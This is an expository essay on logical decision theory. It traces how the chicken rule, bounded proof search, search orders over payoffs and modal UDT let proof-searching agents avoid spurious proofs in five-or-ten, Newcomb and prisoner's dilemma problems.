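Either player would cooperate with an exact copy of itself. To show why A and A′ do not cooperate with each other, Karl considers a model of PA in which the statement "PA is inconsistent" is true. A model of PA is a mathematical structure in which all the axioms of PA hold. The ordinary numbers are one such structure, but some others contain an extra object that satisfies the arithmetical definition of "code of a proof of a contradiction", even though it corresponds to no real proof. Everything PA proves is true in every model of PA, so PA cannot prove a statement that is false in one of these models.

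In Karl's model, every statement counts as provable, so the rule makes both players take the first action they check. A defects and gets 5, and A′ cooperates and gets 0. Anything PA proves about the actual game must also be true in this model, so if PA proves a payoff for A's defection, it must be 5, and if it proves one for the cooperation of A′, it must be 0.

Now suppose A finds a provable payoff for each of its actions. The payoff for D is 5, the highest in the game, so A defects. Since PA is sound, A does receive 5, so A′ must cooperate. But A′ would cooperate only if it had proved a higher payoff for cooperation than for defection, and the only payoff it could prove for cooperation is 0, the lowest in the game. So A′ does not cooperate, and the supposition was wrong. At least one of A's actions has no provable payoff, and A breaks down.

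Karl's argument shows that A breaks down, and the analysis of the second action on each list shows that A′ does too. There are also models in which PA counts as consistent but PA+Con(PA) does not. In these models, the rule makes each player take the action it checks second, so A cooperates and gets 0, while A′ defects and gets 5. The only payoff that A′ could prove for defecting is therefore 5. If A′ proved this and a payoff for cooperating, it would defect, and A would have to cooperate for the proved payoff to be correct, but A does not cooperate because it has broken down.

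Nisan's agents cannot break down, because they take D when they have no proof that C is better. If one of them checked C first and the other D first, they would both defect. The only payoffs PA could prove for either player would be −1 for C and 2 for D, so clause 3 would never apply. Each player would get 0, instead of the 1 they would each get if they checked their actions in the same order.

A lemma from the 2011 discussion might seem to rule out this kind of trouble. Under the lemma, if the rule fires for one player, it fires for all of them, and S can prove this. This is because the conditions for firing, □⊥ for the first action on the list and □□⊥ for the second, depend only on S, not on the player or the game. One participant concluded from the lemma that it was safe to ignore the rule when analysing games.

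The lemma covers players who check their actions in different orders, provided that they use the same S. But it determines only the position on the list at which the rule fires, and different lists may have different actions there. S can prove that if the rule fires for either A or A′, it fires for both and they take opposite actions. Ignoring the rule is safe when the players' lists are the same, as in Nisan's game. The lists must also be long enough for the lemma to hold. If □□□⊥ is true but □□⊥ is false, the rule fires for a player with three actions but not for a player with two.

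One reader of Karl's post suggested getting around the problem by dropping the rule and giving the agent a more powerful oracle that could examine all the theorems of PA at once. The agent would consider every theorem of the form A()=a → U()≥u and take the action with the highest u, or return an error if there was no highest. But suppose PA proves that this agent returns an error. Then PA proves that it takes none of its actions, and so proves A()=a → U()≥u for every a and every u. There is then no highest u, so the agent returns an error. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent returns an error, so it always does.

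The same reader then proposed keeping the rule but having the agent go through the theorems of PA in order, instead of checking actions one at a time. On reaching a theorem that it will not take some action, the agent would take that action. This replaces the list of actions with a list of theorems, which two agents may go through in different orders. They can still cooperate if PA proves that both orders lead to the same action. Otherwise they take different actions in some model of PA, and the problem returns. The reply added that no variant can avoid the difficulty entirely, because there is always a model of PA in which every statement counts as provable, and PA cannot prove anything about the agents that is false in that model.

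Slepnev replied that he had claimed a result only for identical agents. He asked whether an agent should cooperate with a slightly modified version of itself if it cannot prove that the other agent will not take advantage of it. He thought one could design families of different agents that all cooperate with one another, but someone would have to decide how different the members could be. UDT is essentially a theory for a single player that looks for exact logical counterparts of itself in the world, and Slepnev suspected that extending it to games between different players would take "some big new insight".

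## A program that must halt: the rule with limited proof lengths

No computer can implement the provability oracle, so an agent written as an ordinary program has to search for proofs itself and stop at some point. This weakens what the chicken rule can achieve. If the program halts and outputs 2, the record of its run gives a proof in S that A()=2, and therefore that A()≠1. Every action that a halting agent does not take has a disproof of this kind, which is a proof that the agent does not take it. Nesov writes that the best one can hope for is that the agent does not find a disproof before it decides.

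A disproof that retraces the agent's whole run does no harm, because it has to cover the agent's own search and is therefore far longer than any proof the agent has looked at. But shorter disproofs may exist. A comparable case is the statement that S has no proof of a contradiction with n symbols or fewer. Checking every candidate would establish this, but Freund and Pakhomov point out in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) that the number of candidates is exponential in n. Pavel Pudlák nevertheless showed that many theories can prove this statement about themselves in proofs whose length is only polynomial in n. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) counts PA and Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory among them. A fact about a long search can thus have a much shorter proof, so an agent cannot rely on its own running time to ensure that the disproofs are too long for it to find.

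### Nesov's finite diagonal step

In 2012 Nesov replaced the oracle with a finite check. Before it considers any payoff, the agent goes through all proofs in S up to some length G, the guarded length. If it finds a proof of A()≠a for some action a, it takes a. Otherwise it searches for proofs of each action's payoff, shortest first, and takes the best action once it has a payoff for each. An ordinary program can do this given enough time, but someone has to choose G.

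In Newcomb's problem, the choice depends on the two intended proofs, which derive A()=1 → U()=1,000,000 and A()=2 → U()=1,000 from the text of U. Let L be the length of the longer one. The agent decides by the time it has gone through the proofs of length L, so if G is at least L, it cannot prove, before it decides, that it will not take a given action.

This does not yet exclude a spurious payoff. Suppose the intended proof has 400 symbols for one-boxing and 300 for two-boxing, so that L is 400. Suppose S also has a proof of A()=1 → U()=0 with 350 symbols. The agent would reach this proof first, compare 0 with 1,000 and take both boxes. But the two statements about one-boxing can both be true only if the agent does not one-box, so together they give a disproof:

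1. The first 400 symbols prove A()=1 → U()=1,000,000.
2. The next 350 symbols prove A()=1 → U()=0.
3. Perhaps 50 more symbols derive A()≠1, since U has only one output.

This disproof has 800 symbols. If G is 400, the agent doesn't find it and takes both boxes. A()=1 is therefore false, which makes both conditionals true, and nothing rules out the 350-symbol proof. If G is 850, the agent would find the disproof and take one box, making a theorem of S false. If S is sound, this can't happen, so the 350-symbol proof doesn't exist, and the agent one-boxes because it has compared the intended payoffs.

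The same reasoning works for any spurious proof of up to L symbols. Combining it with an intended proof gives a disproof only slightly longer than 2L, so the agent has to apply the rule to all proofs up to that length. Spurious proofs longer than L do no harm because the agent decides before it reaches them. Nesov notes that this gives the same guarantee as an oracle, "albeit at the cost of having to know L".

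### When L depends on the guarded length

One reader objected that G is part of the agent's program, so raising G may lengthen the proofs about the agent, including the intended ones. L would then grow with G, and for some agents no G might be large enough. Nesov agreed that this could happen, though it does not in his example. He replied that one needs an upper bound on L that still holds after one sets G to slightly more than twice that bound.

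Whether such a bound exists depends on how fast L grows with G. Suppose that joining two proofs takes 50 symbols and that L is 100+G/4. The agent then has to guard 2L+50 = 250+G/2 symbols, so any G of 500 or more is enough. If L is 100+G instead, the agent has to guard 250+2G symbols, which is always more than G, so no G is enough.

In Newcomb's problem, the intended proofs do not analyse the agent's code. Even if they copy it out, G appears only as a binary numeral, whose length grows with the logarithm of G, so doubling G adds only a few symbols to each copy. Proof length is more likely to grow faster with G if U contains another program that reasons about the agent, since a proof of the payoff may then have to work through the agent's search.

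Slepnev found a way to avoid choosing G in advance. In *A model of UDT without proof limits*, which he credits partly to Nesov, the agent first looks for a provable payoff for every action. It then sets L to the length of the longest proof it has found, intended or not, and searches for proofs shorter than 10^L symbols that it will not take a particular action. If it finds one, it takes that action. Otherwise, it takes the action with the best payoff.

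In the example above, the agent would find the 350-symbol spurious proof and then guard against proofs of up to 10^350 symbols, including the 800-symbol disproof. As Nesov described it, the agent accepts the first argument it finds about an action and then has to "actively defend it against any close competition".

The method fails if a spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the intended one. The long, pointless computation in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* might create such a gap. When Slepnev published the algorithm, he thought someone could probably construct a problem that defeats it, but he had not found one.

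How U is written also matters more than it did with an oracle. If U is scrambled, the proof that it is equivalent to the original may be so long that the agent cannot prove the intended payoffs within its length limit. Slepnev accepted this because he did not want to treat all universes that return the same value as the same decision problem.

### Rosser's trick and the algorithm of 2023

In 2023 a LessWrong contributor who did not know of the chicken rule rediscovered it by way of Rosser's trick. J. Barkley Rosser introduced this technique in 1936 to improve Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. A consistent S does not prove Gödel's sentence, "this sentence has no proof", but Gödel needed a stronger assumption to show that S does not prove its negation either. Rosser used a different sentence, R: "if this sentence has a proof, its negation has a shorter one". For R, consistency is enough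 in both directions:

- Suppose S is consistent and proves R in n symbols. None of the finitely many shorter strings is a proof of not-R, and S can confirm this by checking them all. S therefore proves that R has a proof and that not-R has no shorter one. This contradicts R, so S also proves not-R and is inconsistent after all.
- Suppose S is consistent and proves not-R in n symbols. S can check that no string of up to n symbols is a proof of R. Any proof of R would therefore be longer than the known proof of not-R, which is just what R requires. S therefore proves R as well, and again it is inconsistent.

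The 2023 algorithm similarly compares the proof of an action's payoff with a proof that the agent won't take that action. It takes the actions one at a time and goes through the proofs in PA in order of length. If it finds a proof of A()≠a, it returns a. If it finds a proof of some payoff for a, it checks the remaining proofs of the same length before recording the payoff and moving on to the next action. After the last action, it returns the one with the highest recorded payoff. The author assumes that PA proves some payoff for every action, since otherwise the search might never end.

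If PA is consistent, every disproof of a is longer than n, the length of the shortest proof of a payoff for a. The agent would have found any shorter disproof first and taken a. This rules out a shortest payoff proof that uses the principle of explosion, because such a proof has to contain a disproof of a and at least one more line. If a disproof had 330 symbols and the spurious payoff proof derived from it had 350, the agent would find the disproof first and take a.

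The author suggested that the agent could also look for longer disproofs, up to, say, length n+100. This margin does not rule out spurious payoffs with other kinds of proof. In the Newcomb example, the agent would stop at the 350-symbol proof and look for disproofs of up to 450 symbols, so it would miss the 800-symbol disproof that combines the spurious and intended proofs.

No fixed margin is enough for proofs of every length. A spurious proof of n symbols can mislead the agent only if the intended proof is at least as long, so a disproof that combines the two has more than 2n symbols. The agent can find that disproof only if the margin is longer than the spurious proof. For example, a margin of 100 symbols could work only if the spurious proof had fewer than 100.

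| Longest disproof the agent looks for | Length in the example | Includes the 800-symbol disproof? |
|---|---|---|
| n (the 2023 algorithm) | 350 | No |
| n+100 (its suggested margin) | 450 | No |
| Slightly more than 2L (Nesov) | 850 | Yes |
| Just under 10^L, with L measured from the proofs found (Slepnev) | Just under 10^350 | Yes |

The smaller margin may still be enough in practice. In the discussion of Slepnev's algorithm, a reader asked why L+1 would not work in place of 10^L. Using L+1 would stop every spurious proof that starts by disproving an action, and nobody in the discussion had an example of any other kind. One reply agreed that L+1 should work in practice and said the larger value was mainly for reassurance and for making it easier to prove things about the agent. Another pointed out that with L+1, two different payoffs for the same action might have proofs of L and L+10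 symbols, and it would then be unclear in what sense the slightly shorter proof was better.

*A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a different proof, in which PA proves that a certain agent gets 0 if it takes action 1, although one would expect it to get 10. The proof is that if the agent takes action 1, its proof search must have succeeded, which leads to the payoff of 0. This proof is short, but every proof that the agent does not take action 1 is long. Nesov's 2L argument does not help here, because it needs a short proof that action 1 yields 10. No such proof exists, because combining it with the short proof that action 1 yields 0 would give a short proof that the agent does not take action 1.

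### Why consistency is enough

Nesov and Slepnev assume that S is sound. The 2023 algorithm only needs PA to be consistent, however many actions there are. The oracle version needed stronger assumptions for longer lists of actions, because S could not confirm that an earlier action had no disproof. Without an oracle, S only has to rule out disproofs up to a certain length, which it can do by checking finitely many strings.

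Suppose the rule fires on the third action, c. The agent searched for disproofs of a and b, found none, then found a disproof of c and returned c. Each step of this run is provable in S, so S proves A()=c. But the disproof of c is a proof in S of A()≠c, so S is inconsistent. The same argument applies to any action on the list.

This changes what happens if S is PA with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent". The oracle agent using S takes the second action on its list without looking at any payoffs. An agent with a finite guard doesn't do this, because the rule would fire only if S were inconsistent, and S is consistent. S still proves that disproofs of both actions exist, but the agent responds only to a disproof it has found. If it guards slightly more than 2L symbols in Newcomb's problem, it compares the intended payoffs and one-boxes, whichever action it checks first.

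If S is consistent and U halts, the agent also receives the payoff it expects. S can check the runs of both programs, so it proves which action the agent takes and what U returns. If S had proved a different payoff for that action, it would be inconsistent.

### The cost of searching, and Löb's theorem for short proofs

All these algorithms are far too slow to run. If proofs use an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10^520 strings of 400 symbols and about 10^1106 strings of 850. Doubling the length squares the number of strings, so extending the chicken rule's proof search from L symbols to 2L requires far more computation, and extending it to 10^L requires much more still.

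A reader of Slepnev's post suggested using the short proofs that S has no contradiction up to a given length. Such a proof could not replace the guard, because a consistent system can prove that an agent that does not follow the rule will not take some action. In the five-or-ten problem, for example, PA is consistent and proves that the agent does not take the ten. Short disproofs are impossible only because the agent would act on them, so its program must search for them.

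In response to the 2023 algorithm, Nesov mentioned the earlier rule and another approach, which describes the agents in provability logic, the formal logic of the symbol □. Agents described this way do not need a separate chicken rule. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length extends the results to agents without oracles.

In one form, this theorem concerns a function f that grows fast enough. If S proves in n symbols that "if P has a proof of at most f(n) symbols, then P", then S proves P. The proof begins with a program R that plays chicken with S:

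1. R goes through all proofs in S up to a certain length. If it finds a proof that R prints something, it halts without printing. If it finds a proof that R prints nothing, it prints something. If it finds neither, it halts without printing.
2. If R found either proof, S could check R's run and prove the opposite. S would then have a proof of a contradiction, with at most f(n) symbols if f grows fast enough.
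3. Suppose S proves in n symbols that it has no such short proof of a contradiction. In slightly more than n symbols, it then proves that R finds nothing and therefore prints nothing.
4. If R searches far enough, it finds this proof and prints something. By step 2, S is inconsistent.

A consistent S therefore cannot prove in n symbols that it has no proof of a contradiction up to f(n) symbols long. Freund and Pakhomov report a sharper limit due to Harvey Friedman and Pudlák. For a large class of theories, a theory's proof that it has no proof of a contradiction up to n symbols long must have at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than 0.

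We can now derive Löb's theorem by adding "not P" to S as an axiom. If S proves that P is true if S has a short proof of it, then the enlarged system proves that S has no short proof of P. Apart from small changes in length, this is equivalent to the enlarged system having no short proof of a contradiction. The enlarged system proves this about itself in about n symbols, so it is inconsistent by the argument above, and S therefore proves P.

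*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) develops a version of the theorem for agents with limited memory and processing speed that write proofs about themselves and one another. One such agent, FairBot, cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if it proves that its opponent will cooperate. According to *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, two FairBots still cooperate when they consider only proofs of limited length, so their cooperation does not depend on infinite computational resources. For the same reason, an agent cannot escape self-fulfilling proofs just by limiting its search. Suppose S has a short proof that, if "the agent takes the five" has a short proof, then the agent takes the five. S then also proves that the agent takes the five.

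## Five dollars or ten: an agent that knows its own search order

Limiting the search does not eliminate self-fulfilling proofs, but a better search order might. The derivation that leads an oracle agent to take five dollars instead of ten depends on the order in which the agent tests possible payoffs. In a paper published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he was a research associate, Benson-Tilsen worked out what such an agent does for every possible order and found that only one kind guarantees the best result. That kind of order has the same effect as the chicken rule. MIRI's *New report* (2014) calls playing chicken "the only way to guarantee optimal behavior for this class of simple agents", so the scope of the claim depends on which agents the class includes.

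### The model

The agent has a provability oracle for PA but no explicit chicken rule. Its actions are numbered, and for each action its program contains a list of all the possible payoffs in some order. It chooses in two steps:

1. For each action a, go through the payoffs on a's list and ask the oracle whether PA proves A()=a → U()=u. Store the first u for which the answer is yes, then move on to the next action.
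2. Take the action with the highest stored payoff. In a tie, take the action with the highest number.

The agent knows its search order in the sense that the lists are part of its program, so PA can prove what the agent would store if certain proofs existed. The lists put payoffs in order, not proofs. Since the oracle finds a proof of any length, a spurious proof has no advantage if it is shorter than the intended one. Demski and Garrabrant also describe the problem that shorter spurious proofs cause for agents that look at short proofs first.

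The model rests on three assumptions:

- There are finitely many actions, though there may be infinitely many possible payoffs.
- The payoff depends only on the action. Two different programs that take the same action in U get the same payoff.
- U is transparent, which means that for each action PA proves a conditional with the true payoff, the one that any program would get by taking that action.

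Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem satisfies all of them, since the predictor uses only the agent's output. The universe in which the 2011 agent breaks down is not transparent, because one action there has no provable payoff. Transparency prevents such breakdowns and ensures that the search through an infinite list ends.

### Why only the first payoff on each list matters

For every action, the agent stores either the true payoff or the first payoff on that action's list, which we can call the opening value. The argument is short:

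1. PA proves the true payoff for the action, so the search stops there at the latest.
2. Suppose it stops earlier, at some other payoff. PA then proves two different payoffs for the same action. Since U returns only one number, PA proves that the agent does not take the action.
3. PA therefore proves every payoff for this action, including the opening value.
4. The search would then have stopped at the opening value, because the agent tests it first.

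If the list for taking the ten is 0, 5, 10, for example, the agent may store 0 or 10, but it will never store 5. The order of the values after the first doesn't matter. PA can carry out this argument, so it can prove that the agent stores either 0 or 10.

If PA is sound, the agent always stores the true payoff for the action it takes. Any other stored value would mean PA had proved that the agent does not take this action.

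### Above, dominates, safe

Benson-Tilsen predicts the agent's choice by comparing actions in pairs, with these definitions:

- One action is **above** another if its true payoff is higher. The other action is then **below** it.
- One action **dominates** another if its true payoff and its opening value are both higher than the other's opening value.
- An action is **safe** if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it.

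When two values are equal, the one that belongs to the higher-numbered action counts as higher, as in the agent's own tie-break.

The agent stores one of two values for each action. If b dominates a, both of b's possible values are higher than a's opening value, so the agent prefers b to a whenever it stores the opening value for a.

The theorem is that exactly one action is safe and that the agent takes it. With two actions, the agent therefore takes the better one unless the worse one dominates it.

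The proof uses Löb's theorem twice. Suppose first that b is below a but dominates it:

1. Assume, within PA, that □(A()≠a).
2. Then PA proves every payoff for a, so the agent stores a's opening value.
3. For b, the agent stores either the true payoff or the opening value, and both are higher than what it stored for a.
4. The agent therefore does not take a. So PA proves □(A()≠a) → A()≠a.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A()≠a, and since PA is sound, the agent does not take a.

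This differs slightly from the derivation for the five-or-ten problem, which began by supposing that the agent provably takes the five. Here we need only suppose that the agent provably rejects the better action. The agent may take some third action instead of b.

Now suppose that the agent takes b, although a is above b and b does not dominate a. This turns out to be impossible:

1. The agent has stored b's true payoff. It cannot have stored a's true payoff, which is higher, so it has stored a's opening value, and this must be lower than b's true payoff.
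2. Since b nevertheless fails to dominate a, b's opening value must be lower than a's opening value.
3. PA can check the proof that made the agent store a's opening value, so PA proves that the agent stores it.
4. Assume, within PA, that □(A()≠b). Then the agent stores b's opening value, which is lower than the value it stores for a, so it does not take b.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A()≠b. But the agent does take b, so PA would be unsound.

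So any action the agent takes is safe. No two actions can both be safe, because the lower one would have to dominate the higher one, which would make the higher one unsafe.

Anyone who knows the true payoffs and the opening values can find the safe action by going through the actions once and keeping the winner of each comparison. The better action wins unless the worse one dominates it. Suppose three actions pay 5, 10 and 20, with opening values 1, 9 and 8. The five does not dominate the ten, since 5 is less than 9, so the ten wins. The ten does dominate the twenty, since 10 and 9 are both more than 8, so the agent takes ten dollars. If the ten's opening value had been 7, the agent would have taken the twenty.

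### Orders that fail and orders that get lucky

In the five-or-ten problem, let taking the five be action 1 and taking the ten be action 2. Everything then depends on whether the five dominates the ten:

| Opening value for the five | Opening value for the ten | Does the five dominate the ten? | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Yes: its payoff (5) and opening value (5) are both more than 0 | The five |
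| 0 | 3 | No: its opening value (0) is less than 3 | The ten |
| 8 | 7 | No: its payoff (5) is less than 7 | The ten |
| Any | 10 | No: its payoff (5) is less than 10 | The ten |

The top row is the order behind the self-fulfilling proof.

In the bottom row, the agent's search for the ten starts at the highest possible payoff. If PA proved that the agent does not take the ten, the agent would store 10 as the payoff for taking it. If PA is sound, the agent would then have to take the five, and the payoff it stored for the five would be the true one, 5. But an agent that compares 5 with 10 takes the ten, which contradicts the proof. So PA has no such proof, regardless of how the agent orders the list for the five.

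The two middle rows succeed only because their opening values happen to suit these payoffs, which the person who writes the lists may not know. With opening values of 8 and 7, if action 1 paid nine dollars instead of five, it would dominate action 2, and the agent would take nine dollars when it could have had ten. With opening values of 0 and 3, the agent would fail if the two actions exchanged payoffs. In *a model of udt with a malicious proof searcher*, Slepnev mentions a similar accident involving the long computation that makes a spurious proof the shorter one. If the branch of U that contains that computation returns 0 instead of 10, the spurious proof may lead the agent to the correct action.

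Starting every search at the lowest possible payoff is about the worst choice, even though it looks cautious, because the agent then takes the last action on its list whatever the payoffs are. The opening values are all equal, so the tie-break makes the highest-numbered action dominate the others. The agent therefore gets only five dollars if the five comes last. In Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is action 2, it takes both boxes and gets 1,000.

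The theorem also confirms Nesov's remark about an agent that starts with a payoff of 0 for one-boxing and 1,000 for two-boxing. Two-boxing dominates, so the agent two-boxes. Any starting payoff above 1,000 for one-boxing would have prevented this, but only because two-boxing pays no more than 1,000.

### The order that always works

Someone may know the possible payoffs but not which action leads to which. By Benson-Tilsen's corollary, they can then be sure the agent will get the best available payoff only if every list starts with a value at least as high as any possible payoff.

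Such lists work because no action's true payoff can exceed another action's opening value. A worse action therefore cannot dominate a better one, and the safe action is the one with the highest payoff.

Lower opening values are risky. Suppose the lowest opening value is 50 and a payoff of 60 is also possible. (If several actions open with 50, the one with the lowest number counts as the lowest.) Another action may pay 60, and its opening value also counts as higher, so it dominates the lowest action. The agent will then never take the lowest action, even if it pays a million.

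If there is no highest payoff, each list can start with a symbol ∞ that counts as higher than every number. U never returns ∞, so PA can prove A()=a → U()=∞ only if it proves A()≠a. Asking the oracle about ∞ therefore amounts to asking whether PA proves that the agent will not take a, which is the check that the chicken rule requires.

If PA proved that the agent does not take some action, the agent would store ∞ for that action. It would then take an action for which it had stored ∞, and PA would have proved that it does not take this action, so PA would be unsound. If PA is sound, the agent therefore never stores ∞. It stores the true payoff for every action and takes the best one.

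An agent with the explicit rule acts as soon as it finds a disproof, while this agent first goes through all its lists and then takes the highest-numbered action that has a disproof. The last action here therefore corresponds to the first action in Slepnev's agent. PA disproves this last action only if PA is inconsistent.

Starting each list with the highest possible payoff, when there is one, gives the same guarantee but makes the agent a little more predictable. Suppose both lists in the five-or-ten problem start with 10, and taking the ten is again action 2. PA proves that the agent stores 10 for the ten and that a tie goes to the ten, so PA proves A()=10. PA therefore also proves A()≠5, and the agent stores a spurious payoff of 10 for the five. This does no harm, since the agent takes the ten anyway. In general, PA can prove that this agent won't take some action only when the agent takes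 an action that really pays the maximum.

Strictly, the corollary has an exception here, because the highest-numbered action may open with the second-highest payoff. Suppose the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, and the last action opens with 5 and all the others with 10. Since a tie at 5 goes to the last action, another action can dominate it only by paying 10, in which case the agent loses nothing by rejecting the last action. The corollary's proof fails here because it assumes that the rejected action could pay more than the one that dominates it. When there is no highest payoff, that assumption is correct, and so is the word "only" in the corollary.

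### What "only" covers

The corollary compares different lists inside one program, so it does not show that every successful agent must begin its lists this way. An agent with an explicit chicken rule can use any lists in a transparent universe, because a sound PA then proves only one payoff for each action. The order of the lists has to serve the rule's purpose only if the program has no separate step for the rule.

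The reasoning does extend beyond lists, however. Take any agent with two actions that learns about a transparent U only by asking the oracle about statements of the form A()=a → U()=u, and that always returns an action. If the oracle says yes to every such question, the agent still has to do something. Call the action it takes in that case a, and the other action b. Now suppose the oracle says yes to every payoff for b but only to the true payoff for a, and the agent again takes a. Then PA can reason as follows:

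1. If PA proves A()≠b, the oracle says yes to every payoff for b.
2. Whatever the oracle says about a, the agent takes a.
3. So □(A()≠b) → A()≠b, and by Löb's theorem, A()≠b.

The agent will never take b, however much b pays. To be sure of the best payoff, it must therefore take b when PA proves only that it won't take b, and take a when PA proves that it will take neither. This is the chicken rule, applied to a before b.

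An agent can avoid this conclusion, for example by working out what U would return if a constant program replaced A. But someone then has to find all the copies of A in U.

The guarantee also fails for a program that examines the options of another program. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) applies the best-first agent, which looks for a proof of the best outcome before it considers the next best, to a program that always outputs Low. The options High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program does not choose Med, and therefore that if it chooses Med, the outcome is 3, so the search may pick Med as the best option. An agent searching for proofs about itself would act on such a proof and make it false, but a program that always outputs Low cannot.

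The theorem does not apply when U is not transparent, which can happen when U contains other agents that search for proofs. It also does not apply directly to agents without an oracle, which may be unable to find a proof that exists. Benson-Tilsen finds it unappealing that an agent must limit its knowledge of itself, and treats the result as "some small evidence" that such a limit may be unavoidable for agents that know every logical consequence of their beliefs.

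## Searching from the best outcome down: the rule without a separate step

Benson-Tilsen's agent behaves as if it followed the chicken rule when each of its lists starts with the highest possible payoff, but it still has to store a payoff for every action before it compares them. A simpler agent needs neither the lists nor the comparison. It looks for an action that provably leads to the best outcome, then for one that provably leads to the second-best, and so on. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, define this best-first agent for a finite set of actions and a finite list of outcomes:

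```
for each outcome o, from best to worst:
    for each action a, in a fixed order:
        if PA proves "A()=a → U()=o":
            return a
return the first action
```

The agent needs a provability oracle, which Soares and Fallenstein accept because they want to define what it means to choose the best action, not to write a practical program. Unlike the 2011 agent, it always chooses an action. It doesn't need a provable payoff for every action, and if it finds no proof at all, it takes the first action.

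Their example is a prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy. A player gets 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating against a defector. The agent considers cooperation (C) before defection (D):

1. Does PA prove A()=C → U()=3? No. If the agent cooperates, so does the copy, and the payoff is 2.
2. Does PA prove A()=D → U()=3? No. If the agent defects, so does the copy, and the payoff is 1.
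3. Does PA prove A()=C → U()=2? Yes, so the agent cooperates.

The first two answers need more care, as noted in a footnote. If PA could prove A()=D, for example, it could also prove A()=C → U()=3, by the principle of explosion. The agent's behaviour rules out a proof of that implication. PA proves that cooperating yields 2, so if it also proved that cooperating yields 3, it would prove A()≠C. But the agent would find the proof about 3 at step 1 and cooperate, so PA would have proved a falsehood. Likewise, a proof of the statement in step 2 would give a proof of A()≠D, but the agent would then defect.

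The paper's other attempt at a decision theory uses a graph in which one node stands for the agent's algorithm, so changing that node changes both players' moves. But whoever draws the graph has to recognise every copy of the algorithm and specify how a change in one algorithm affects others that merely resemble it. Proof search needs no separate method for either task, because any proof of A()=C → U()=2 already traces the effects of the agent's output through U.

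### Why the agent needs no separate rule

The argument for the prisoner's dilemma works for any universe. Call the first outcome on the list "best", and suppose that PA proves A()≠a for some action a.

1. PA then proves A()=a → U()=best, because the premise is refutable.
2. The agent therefore finds an action while it is still searching for the best outcome. This is either a or an action it considers before a.
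3. If it takes a, PA has proved a falsehood. Since PA is sound, the agent must take some other action, b.
4. The agent takes b only because PA proves A()=b → U()=best. This is true, so the agent gets the best outcome.

Either the agent gets the best outcome on its list, or there is no action that PA proves the agent will not take. In the second case, PA proves at most one outcome for each action, which the explicit rule also guarantees for the 2011 agent.

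Consistency of the proof system guarantees the result only for the first action the agent considers, although Soares and Fallenstein say that the result follows from the consistency of PA. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma use S, which is PA with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent". S proves that S proves everything, including the statement in step 1, A()=C → U()=3, so S proves that the agent cooperates. It therefore proves A()≠D, which implies A()=D → U()=3. S also proves that the agent gets 2 by cooperating, so, because S is consistent, it does not prove A()=C → U()=3. The oracle answers no at step 1 and yes at step 2, and both players defect and get 1 each. The 2011 agent has the same weakness, so putting the rule into the search order does not remove the need for a sound proof system.

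The 2011 agent breaks down in the universe that pays 5 if S is consistent and 10 if it is not, but the best-first agent does better there. If S is sound, the best-first agent finds no proof of 10 for either action and no proof of 5 for action 1. But S proves A()=2 → U()=5 because, as before, an inconsistent S would make the agent take action 1. So the agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

### The same agent in provability logic

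Slepnev had described an equivalent agent in 2014, in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (the page is dated 2017 because of a site move). He used provability logic, the logic of □. According to Arbital's *Provability logic*, its axioms include all propositional tautologies, the principle that □(P → Q) and □P imply □Q, and a version of Löb's theorem, □(□P → P) → □P. Provability logic is a modal logic, so the best-first agent is also called "modal UDT".

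In the simplest case, the agent either acts or does not, and either gets a desired outcome or does not. Let a be the statement that it acts and o the statement that it gets the outcome. The agent acts exactly when □(a → o) holds, meaning that PA proves that acting leads to the outcome.

Since the outcome o may depend on the action a, the agent's action has to satisfy an equation that mentions the action. A fixed point is a statement A that satisfies A ↔ □(A → O), where O is o with A substituted for a. Provability logic guarantees that a fixed point exists, because a and o occur only inside the box.

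Suppose first that the agent gets the outcome if and only if it acts, so that o=a. Then A ↔ □(A → A). PA proves A → A because it is a tautology, so A is true, which means the agent acts and gets the outcome.

Suppose the agent gets the outcome exactly when it does not act, like the agent that gets chocolate only by saying no. Then o=¬a, where ¬ means "not". The statement A → ¬A is equivalent to ¬A, so the equation becomes A ↔ □¬A. By the same argument as for the first action on the 2011 agent's list, PA proves ¬A exactly when PA is inconsistent, so the solution is □⊥. PA is consistent, so A is false, which means the agent does not act and gets the outcome.

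Slepnev also considers outcomes that are certain or impossible. If the outcome is certain, the agent acts. If it is impossible, the solution is again □⊥, so the agent does not act. The agent gets the outcome in every case except the last, where no action could produce it.

An agent with more options makes several yes-or-no choices. It finds every provable sentence of the form "if I make these choices, I get this outcome" and picks the choices with the best outcome. Suppose it gets the desired outcome only by answering yes to the first question and no to the second. PA proves that this combination works, so the agent will pick some combination that provably works. Since PA is sound, the combination it picks does work, so it must be yes to the first question and no to the second.

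In a comment, Fallenstein turned this into a general definition. A decision theory is a set of formulas in which the actions and outcomes occur only inside boxes, while a decision problem is a set of formulas that may mention the actions anywhere. They differ because U can run the agent, while the agent can only reason about U by proof. Provability logic is decidable, so an ordinary computer can work out what these agents do, even though the agents use an oracle.

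The method needs a provable outcome, which is a problem if U involves chance. Soares and Fallenstein mention an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma that makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. Neither of the agent's moves then guarantees a particular payoff. Demski suggested in a comment that the outcomes could stand for expected values. Cooperating would then be worth 0.8×2 + 0.2×0 = 1.6, and defecting 0.8×1 + 0.2×3 = 1.4. An agent that looks for a proof of 1.6 before a proof of 1.4 would cooperate. Demski proposed searching for lower bounds when exact expected values are too hard to compute.

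### Why the 2011 agent had the rule

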